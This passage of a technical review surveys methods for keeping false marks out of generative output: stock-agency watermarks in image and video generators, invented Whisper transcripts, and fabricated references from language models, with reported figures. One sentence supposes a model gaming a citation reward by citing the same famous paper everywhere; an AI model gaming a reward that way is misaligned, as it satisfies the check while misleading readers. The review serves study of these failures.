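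output = W · z + α · A · Bᵀ · z

Here *z* is the input to a layer, *W* is the original weights, and *A* and *B* are the two small tables of numbers that make up the adapter. The adapter has its full effect when *α* is 1 and no effect when *α* is 0.

Guo and colleagues' only evidence about watermarks is the first frames of some clips at several values of *α*, in which the watermark fades as *α* falls. They measured how well the clips matched their prompts and kept the intended style, and how smoothly they moved, but they did not count watermarks. The frames make it plausible that the adapter had absorbed much of the watermark, but they don't show how often one still appeared. A logo that stays still while everything else moves is also a pattern that the part of the model that learns movement could pick up.

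Wu, Si and colleagues (2023), in *VideoBooth*, did the reverse and added a part that stays in the model. Their video generator had learned the WebVid watermark, so they inserted six blocks of new layers just before its final layer, then trained them and the final layer on videos without watermarks from another collection. The new blocks calculate a correction, initially zero, which the model adds to its own result.

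Wu and colleagues state that this correction removed the watermark without affecting the model's abilities, but they give no numbers or before-and-after pictures. They also switched the correction off when they compared VideoBooth with other systems, so its published quality scores are not evidence for or against the claim.

*ArtiFade* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports numbers for a narrower task. Textual Inversion teaches an image generator a new "word" for a particular object, such as the user's dog, from a few photographs. If those photographs have watermarks, the generator also reproduces the watermarks when given the new word. The researchers stamped each of ten kinds of watermark on clean photographs of 20 subjects and learned a word from each of the 200 marked sets. They then trained the generator to produce the clean photograph when given the word learned from the marked ones.

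They tested the result on 16 new subjects. Their main measure of success was a ratio:

R = similarity to the clean photographs ÷ similarity to the marked photographs

A value above 1 means the generated pictures look more like the clean set. The table shows results for the kinds of watermark used in training, with similarity measured with DINO, an image-recognition model.

| Method | Similarity to the clean subject | Ratio *R* |
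|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion, clean photographs | 0.488 | 1.349 |
| Textual Inversion, marked photographs | 0.217 | 0.852 |
| ArtiFade, marked photographs | 0.337 | 1.300 |
| ArtiFade with most of its training left out | 0.154 | 1.412 |

By this ratio, ArtiFade comes close to training on clean photographs, though its pictures resemble the subject less. It also did well on kinds of watermark not used in training. But the ratio is a poor substitute for counting watermarks, because a picture of something else can score well if it looks even less like the marked photographs than like the clean ones. For the version in the last row, the researchers trained only one extra word and left the rest of the generator unchanged. It had the best ratio of all, even better than with clean photographs, but its pictures hardly resembled the subject.

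ArtiFade also needs clean pictures, which are easy to get for 20 subjects. But a developer with clean versions of an entire training set would not need the method.

### Teaching a speech model to write nothing

The best measurements of a training fix come from speech recognition, where any transcript of a recording without speech is false. Zolkepli retrained Whisper large-v3 and measured how often it invented words and how well it still transcribed real speech.

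Adding recordings without speech, paired with empty transcripts, to the training data can reduce the words a speech recognition model invents, but it can also make the model miss real speech. A Malaysian version of Whisper trained this way wrote words for only 9% of clips of non-speech sounds, compared with 90% for Whisper large-v3. However, it recovered only 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech.

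Zolkepli therefore used speech software to generate recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". This gave 22,845 training clips in which the phrase was the correct transcript. The model now had both examples in which it should write the phrase and examples in which it should not, and they differed in whether the audio contained speech.

He trained 33 pairs of models. The two models in each pair had the same settings, but only one got the spoken phrases. The table shows three pairs with different adapter sizes. The second column covers 4,421 real recordings in which a speech detector found no voice. The last column gives the share of wrong characters, averaged over 58 languages.

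| Model | Writes words without speech | Recovers spoken phrases | English word error rate | Character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Size 16, without spoken phrases | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 53.7% |
| Size 16, with spoken phrases | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |
| Size 64, without spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
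| Size 64, with spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| Size 128, without spoken phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |
| Size 128, with spoken phrases | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% |

The spoken phrases reduced invented words in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved the recovery of real phrases in 32. The exceptions include the size 64 and size 128 pairs in the table, where the model without the phrases invented fewer words but missed much of what people said.

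Zolkepli considers the size 64 model with spoken phrases the best. On quiet background noise, it reduced the number of clips with invented words from 26 of 42 (61.9%) to one (2.4%). On the real recordings without speech, it still produced text almost half the time. Its English error rate of 4.1% slightly exceeds the 4% limit he set for a usable model. The size 16 model with spoken phrases stays within that limit but invents words more often.

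Every retrained model was worse than the original across the 58 languages. A test in English alone would have missed this damage, which the spoken phrases usually reduced but never removed. The recovery test and the training clips both used synthetic speech, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the artificial voices. The published rates also don't separate subtitle credits from other invented text.

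The models trained without the spoken phrases usually had a lower training loss, even though most of them were worse. Empty transcripts are easy to predict, and they made up 77% of these models' training clips, compared with 47% for the others. A developer who chose between the two kinds of model by training loss would usually have picked the worse one.

### Rewarding a model for declining

A language model should also be able to decline when asked for a paper it can't recall. Right-or-wrong grading discourages this because declining scores no better than a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei et al., 2025) changes the reinforcement learning reward so that a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1.

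The training method, called group relative policy optimisation, makes the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another. Each answer receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, giving one correct answer and five wrong ones, and declining twice. The middle column below shows an ordinary reward, which gives −1 for anything except a correct answer.

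| Answer | Advantage, ordinary reward | Advantage, three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | +0.71 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.71 |

The three-way reward encourages honest refusals, though less than correct answers, whereas the ordinary reward discourages refusals as strongly as wrong answers. The three-way reward does not train the model to refuse everything, because if the model began answering correctly six times out of eight, the average reward would rise above zero and declining would have a negative advantage.

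Wei and colleagues report that the three-way reward reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on four sets of factual questions. This is the closest measured result for fabricated citations, but it is indirect, since none of the tests requires references. The method also can't teach a model to decline to answer if the model never declines by chance. When all eight answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them.

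In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick and colleagues at DeepMind trained an earlier system, GopherCite, to support its answers with quotations from web pages, using a reward model based on people's judgements. Raters found 80% of its answers to one set of questions both plausible and supported by the quotation. This rose to 90% when the system declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest. The software forced every quotation to match its page word for word, so the absence of invented quotations did not result from the training.

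For references written from memory, the three-way reward could give 1 for a real paper, 0 for a blank and −1 for an invented paper. A model with a 30% chance of naming a real paper would lose 0.4 points on average by guessing, so it would score better by leaving the space blank. But a reward that checks only whether a paper exists would be easy to exploit, because the model could cite the same famous paper in every answer. The reward would also have to check that the paper supports the claim, which is much harder to automate than a catalogue search.

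## Suppressing false marks when the output is generated

Most users of a generative model can't retrain it, but they can steer it while it generates and check its output afterwards. For pictures and transcripts, they usually try to keep false marks out. References are harder because readers want sources, and a source helps only if it exists and supports the text.

### Steering a picture away from a watermark

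Many image generators accept a negative prompt, which describes what the picture should leave out. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, write the calculation as

ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, p<sub>+</sub>) − w · ε<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, p<sub>−</sub>)

At each step, the network *ε*<sub>θ</sub> estimates the noise in the unfinished picture *x*<sub>t</sub> twice, once with the ordinary prompt *p*<sub>+</sub> and once with the negative prompt *p*<sub>−</sub>. The software pushes the first estimate away from the second to get a combined estimate, *ε̂*, which it uses to remove noise. The number *w* sets how far it pushes. If the negative prompt is empty, this is the standard guidance that strengthens a prompt's influence.

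Suppose a pale logo would cross a pixel. The network estimates the noise there as 0.3 with the ordinary prompt and 0.2 with the prompt "watermark". If *w* is 3, the combined estimate is 4 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The software then subtracts more noise and leaves the pixel darker than either prompt alone would.

If both estimates were 0.3, the combined estimate would also be 0.3, whatever the value of *w*. So a negative prompt can do little about a mark that the ordinary prompt evokes just as strongly. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) reports failures consistent with this. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 failed to remove a pink elephant named in the negative prompt. The ordinary prompt also mentioned the elephant, saying that it "cannot be seen anywhere". *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) also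 warns of poor results when the two prompts overlap in meaning.

Negative prompts also take effect late. Ban and colleagues tracked which part of the picture each word influenced in Stable Diffusion 2, over 30 steps. The word "glasses" acted on a woman's face within the first four steps when it was in the ordinary prompt, but only from the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt. The network processes the two prompts separately, so the negative prompt can't act on a face until the ordinary prompt has produced one. In one failed attempt to remove a potted plant, the negative prompt reached the right spot when the plant was almost complete, and it changed only fine details.

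Using a negative prompt only at the start can add the object it was meant to keep out. When the researchers applied "glasses" as a negative prompt for just the first three steps, glasses appeared in a picture that otherwise had none.

### How often negative prompts work

The success rate depends heavily on what the user wants to remove. Ban and colleagues generated pictures from ordinary captions, had GPT-4V list the objects in them, and then generated the pictures again with one of those objects in the negative prompt. The object disappeared in 63% of cases by GPT-4V's judgement and 80% by people's. (The caption of the results table switches these figures with those for a variant method, but the published ratios fit only this reading.)

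Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*. They collected 200 cases in which the image generator FLUX often added something nobody had requested, such as a bathtub when asked for "a bathroom". This is the closest published test to the problem of unrequested watermarks. People judged only 36% of the images made with ordinary negative prompts to be both free of the unwanted addition and faithful to the prompt.

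Their own method raised this to 71%. It works on values inside the network and subtracts only the part of the negative prompt's contribution that does not overlap with the ordinary prompt's:

new value = Z<sub>+</sub> − α · (Z<sub>−</sub> − the part of Z<sub>−</sub> that lies along Z<sub>+</sub>)

*Z*<sub>+</sub> and *Z*<sub>−</sub> are the contributions of the two prompts, and *α* sets the strength. Without this correction, the pictures broke down into noise before the unwanted object disappeared. When a picture was generated normally and an editing model was then asked to remove the object, the better of two editors succeeded 52% of the time. The editors struggled when removing an object meant rebuilding the scene, so they may do better with a logo, which only lies on top of it.

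Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, tried to remove essential parts of objects, such as the wheels of a bicycle. Ordinary negative prompts succeeded in 30% of cases, as judged by another model. The researchers' method reverses the sign of the negative prompt's contribution inside the network. At its stronger setting, it succeeded in 54.5% of cases, but 13% of its pictures no longer matched the main prompt. They designed it for fast generators that need one to eight steps. The standard formula works badly on these models and can produce garish colours or a mixture of the main and negative prompts.

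Writing "no watermark" in the main prompt is a poor substitute for a negative prompt. In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026), people could still see the unwanted thing in 87% of the images whose prompts ruled it out. Guo and Du tested both approaches on the model Qwen-Image. It left out the unwanted part in 19% of cases with a negative prompt and in 10% when the main prompt ruled it out.

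None of these studies counted watermarks. The evidence on watermarks comes from users' posts in the Getty case, and it conflicts. In a discussion of Stable Diffusion 2.1, one user recommended "watermark" or "text" as a negative prompt and said the mark "usually goes away in my experience". The user who posted the Japanese temple garden found that with "text" as the negative prompt, "some form of ghost proof stamp shows up". The High Court of Justice also quoted a user from another thread, who complained of many watermarks "even if I put watermark in the negative prompts".

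All three could be right. If the negative prompt acts on a mark late, it would leave a ghost, as with the potted plant. The word in the prompt may also be only weakly associated with the logo, since web captions normally describe the scene and not the banner across it. A model trained on pictures whose captions mention their watermarks should respond better to the same negative prompt.

A company can add negative prompts without involving its users. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*: even a vague request like "videogame, plumber" can produce Nintendo's Mario. They found that rewriting the user's prompt was not enough alone, and recommended combining it with negative prompts that name the character and its typical features. For watermarks, the negative prompts would name the agencies, so the company would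 need to know in advance whose logos the model has learned.

### Removing a direction from Whisper's activity

Speech recognition again offers better measurements than image generation. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, change the model's hidden states while it runs and leave its weights alone. They prepare the change in three steps:

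1. They run Whisper on clips of everyday noises and separate the clips for which it invents text from those for which it correctly writes nothing.
2. They pair clips from the two groups and subtract the hidden states at one layer. Both clips in a pair are noise, so the difference mostly reflects whether Whisper invents text.
3. They find the few directions in which these differences are largest. For the large-v3 model, they use four, which together form the "hallucination space".

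When Whisper transcribes a new recording, the software removes the part of each hidden state *h* that lies along those directions:

h̃ = h − α · (h · Bᵀ) · B

The rows of *B* are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and *α* sets how much to remove. For example, if a hidden state has only two numbers, (5, 0), and the single direction is (0.6, 0.8), the state extends 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3 units along that direction. With *α* at 1, the software subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along the direction.

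The change raises the probability Whisper assigns to no speech, and the standard software discards the text when that probability exceeds 0.6. The researchers tested two versions. One applies the change to every recording, while the gated version applies it only if unmodified Whisper gives a no-speech probability of at least 0.05. The table compares them for large-v3. The first column of figures averages the rates for three collections of sounds, and the other two come from clear audiobook recordings.

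| Method | Text for clips without speech | Word error rate on speech | Speech clips wrongly discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Whisper | 47.2% | 4.1% | 0.04% |
| Projection on every recording | 0.9% | 13.0% | 10.5% |
| Gated projection | 4.1% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Separate speech detector | 5.2% | 2.7% | 0% |

Projection works, but the gated version also discards real speech, about one audiobook clip in 35, and losing a sentence can matter more than adding an invented "thank you". The speech detector, part of a program called WhisperX, did nearly as well on noise without discarding any speech. It is the better choice for anyone who can run a second program, though Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala count not needing one as an advantage of their method. Both methods did far better than the researchers' version of the phrase filter.

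Each test clip contained either speech or no speech. The researchers did not test long recordings, although subtitle credits also appear at the end of real conversations. Similar interventions for references are less advanced, since switching off the neurons linked to citation errors brought only small and uncertain gains.

### Allowing only references that exist

Constrained decoding prevents a language model from writing anything outside an approved list. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao and colleagues, 2020) used it to make a model name only existing Wikipedia articles, and the same technique works for references. The software stores the approved references in a prefix tree, where entries that begin alike share a branch until they differ. Here is a tree of three real references, shortened to title, venue and year, with the longest title cut off:

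```
start
├─ Generative adversarial
│   ├─ nets → NeurIPS → 2014
│   └─ networks → Communications of the ACM → 2020
└─ RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves …
    → Journal of Marketing Research → 2005
```

At each token, the software looks up which tokens can come next in the tree, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest:

new probability = old probability ÷ total old probability of the allowed tokens

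Suppose the model has written "Generative adversarial" and gives "networks" a probability of 0.70, "nets" 0.10 and all other continuations together 0.20. The software rules out the others, so "networks" rises to 0.875 and "nets" to 0.125. If the model picks "nets", the only possible venue is NeurIPS. This would prevent GPT-4.1's blend of the two papers, which put the "nets" title in the other paper's journal. It would also prevent the false marketing reference, because the tree has no branch for "Customer Data" after "RFM and CLV: Using".

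Every finished reference must therefore match a database entry. The cited work will exist if the database is accurate, but some catalogues have picked up invented references from published papers. The model also cannot cite a real paper that is missing from the database.

The tree doesn't ensure that the reference is relevant. If asked for a paper on asthma, the model would still have to choose from the same three. It might give "Generative" a probability of 0.0003% as the first word and "RFM" 0.0001%, which rescaling turns into 75% and 25%. The rescaled figures no longer show how poorly the papers fit. Software can avoid this by checking the total probability before rescaling, or by adding a branch that lets the model cite nothing.

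A real reference may also fail to support the claim beside it. DeepMind's GopherCite could quote only text that appeared word for word on a web page, yet raters still found a fifth of its answers to one set of questions implausible or unsupported. Constrained decoding can even make a bad citation harder to catch, because a reader who looks it up will find a real paper and may not check whether it supports the claim.

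### Looking references up and repairing them

Software can also let the model write freely and then correct the result against a catalogue. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested this on BibTeX entries, the labelled records that many scientists' software uses to build reference lists. Despite the title, the study used single requests, not agents working on a manuscript. It asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, for the BibTeX entries of 931 real papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Each request included the paper's title and first author, or both authors if there were two.

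Of the 23,103 fields, 83.6% were correct, but only 50.9% of the 2,793 entries had no errors. The table shows error rates for all papers, for highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, and for papers from 2025 and 2026.

| Field | All papers | Highly cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry type | 8.9% | 0.6% | 27.6% |
| Author | 8.9% | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| Year | 11.7% | 1.3% | 33.0% |
| Venue | 12.4% | 2.6% | 33.0% |
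| Volume | 16.7% | 10.2% | 42.8% |
| Title | 19.4% | 9.4% | 28.4% |
| Pages | 22.5% | 6.8% | 58.6% |
| DOI | 24.5% | 10.0% | 47.8% |
| Issue number | 28.0% | 25.9% | 40.7% |
| All fields | 16.4% | 7.3% | 35.0% |

Most of these errors are omissions, not fabrications. The model left out a value in 10.1% of fields and was partly right in 3.5%, often with a small difference in the title. It made up 1.8% of the values and took 1.0% from another paper. The author score is lenient because it is based only on the first author's surname. Requiring every surname roughly doubles the error rate, to 20%.

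The gap between famous and recent papers suggests that the models still relied on memory. They searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, and GPT-5 typically consulted dozens of sources for each, so the main difficulty was using the search results.

The researchers then added clibib, a small program that takes an identifier such as a DOI and fetches the publisher's record, so that no model writes the details. In one setup, the model searched for the paper and called clibib itself. In the other, the model wrote an entry using ordinary search, separate software fetched the record, and the model revised its entry field by field. Gemini could not call clibib itself because Google's interface did not allow the tool alongside search.

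| Correct fields | Search only | Model calls clibib | Separate lookup, then revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | – | 94.9% |

With the separate lookup, the share of entirely correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision fixed 52.3% of the errors. It introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% when the models called clibib themselves.

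The researchers attribute the improvement to separating searching from revising, but the separate lookup also had the advantage of starting from the web address or DOI stored in the test set. A model calling clibib had to find the paper first, as an author's software often would. The researchers also used clibib to build many of the correct answers, so some of the improvement may only reflect clibib's output being compared with answers it had helped produce.

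Every paper in the study was real, so it tested corrupted references but not invented ones. When the lookup found no record, or one with a very different title, the software kept the model's entry. That makes sense when the paper is known to exist, but it would leave an invented reference untouched. A tool for ordinary use should flag or delete an entry when the lookup fails, even though deletion would sometimes remove a reference to a real paper. When models called clibib, 11% of lookups found nothing, and the rate was higher for recent papers.

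### Asking the model more than once

Without a catalogue, software can test how stable the model's answers are. The method Agrawal used to detect invented references can also decide which ones to withhold:

1. The model writes a reference.
2. In several new conversations, the software gives the model only the title and asks who wrote the paper.
3. The software compares the lists of authors and drops the reference if they differ too much.

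A simple measure of agreement between two lists is

overlap = names on both lists ÷ names on either list

If one answer is "Fader, Hardie and Lee" and another is "Fader and Hardie", the overlap is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. Two lists with no names in common have an overlap of 0.

The check works because guesses vary. If a model spreads its answers evenly over ten possible author lists, three answers will all agree only 1% of the time. But if it gives one particular wrong list 90% of the time, all three will agree, and the false reference will pass, about 73% of the time. A low temperature setting makes such repetition more likely.

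Kalai and colleagues had models decline short factual questions when two attempts gave different answers. Between a third and two-thirds of each model's errors remained, because the model had given the same wrong answer both times.

Asking the question in reverse catches some of these errors. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous image classification paper he didn't write, and it might have given the same answer every time. If asked who wrote that paper, it would probably have named the real authors, and the contradiction would have exposed the mistake. This check fails if the model makes the same false association in both directions.

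The check also rejects real references. When a paper is rarely cited, models get almost all of its authors wrong, so their answers about a real but obscure paper may vary as much as their answers about an invented one. A strict threshold would leave mostly famous work in the reference list.

### What each method secures

| Method | False mark absent | Source exists | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
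| Negative prompt | Sometimes, perhaps with a ghost | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Whisper projection | Usually, for clips without speech | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Constrained decoding | Invented references only | Yes, if the database is sound | No |
| Lookup and repair | Only if failed lookups lead to deletion | Yes, if the record matches | No |
| Repeated questions | Often, if the guesses scatter | More likely, but not certain | No |

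Keeping an agency's logo out of generated pictures is enough, since the agency made none of them. It is also easy to stop a model from giving references, but doing so is often useless. The models in Naser's study gave no references when told not to cite anything, which left readers with no sources to check.

None of the methods for references ensures that a source supports the claim it is cited for, because none compares the two. To compare them, software has to retrieve the text of the paper, not just its catalogue record, and a person or another model has to judge whether it supports the claim. The full text may be behind a paywall, and the judgement can be wrong, particularly when the paper is on the right subject but does not quite support the claim.
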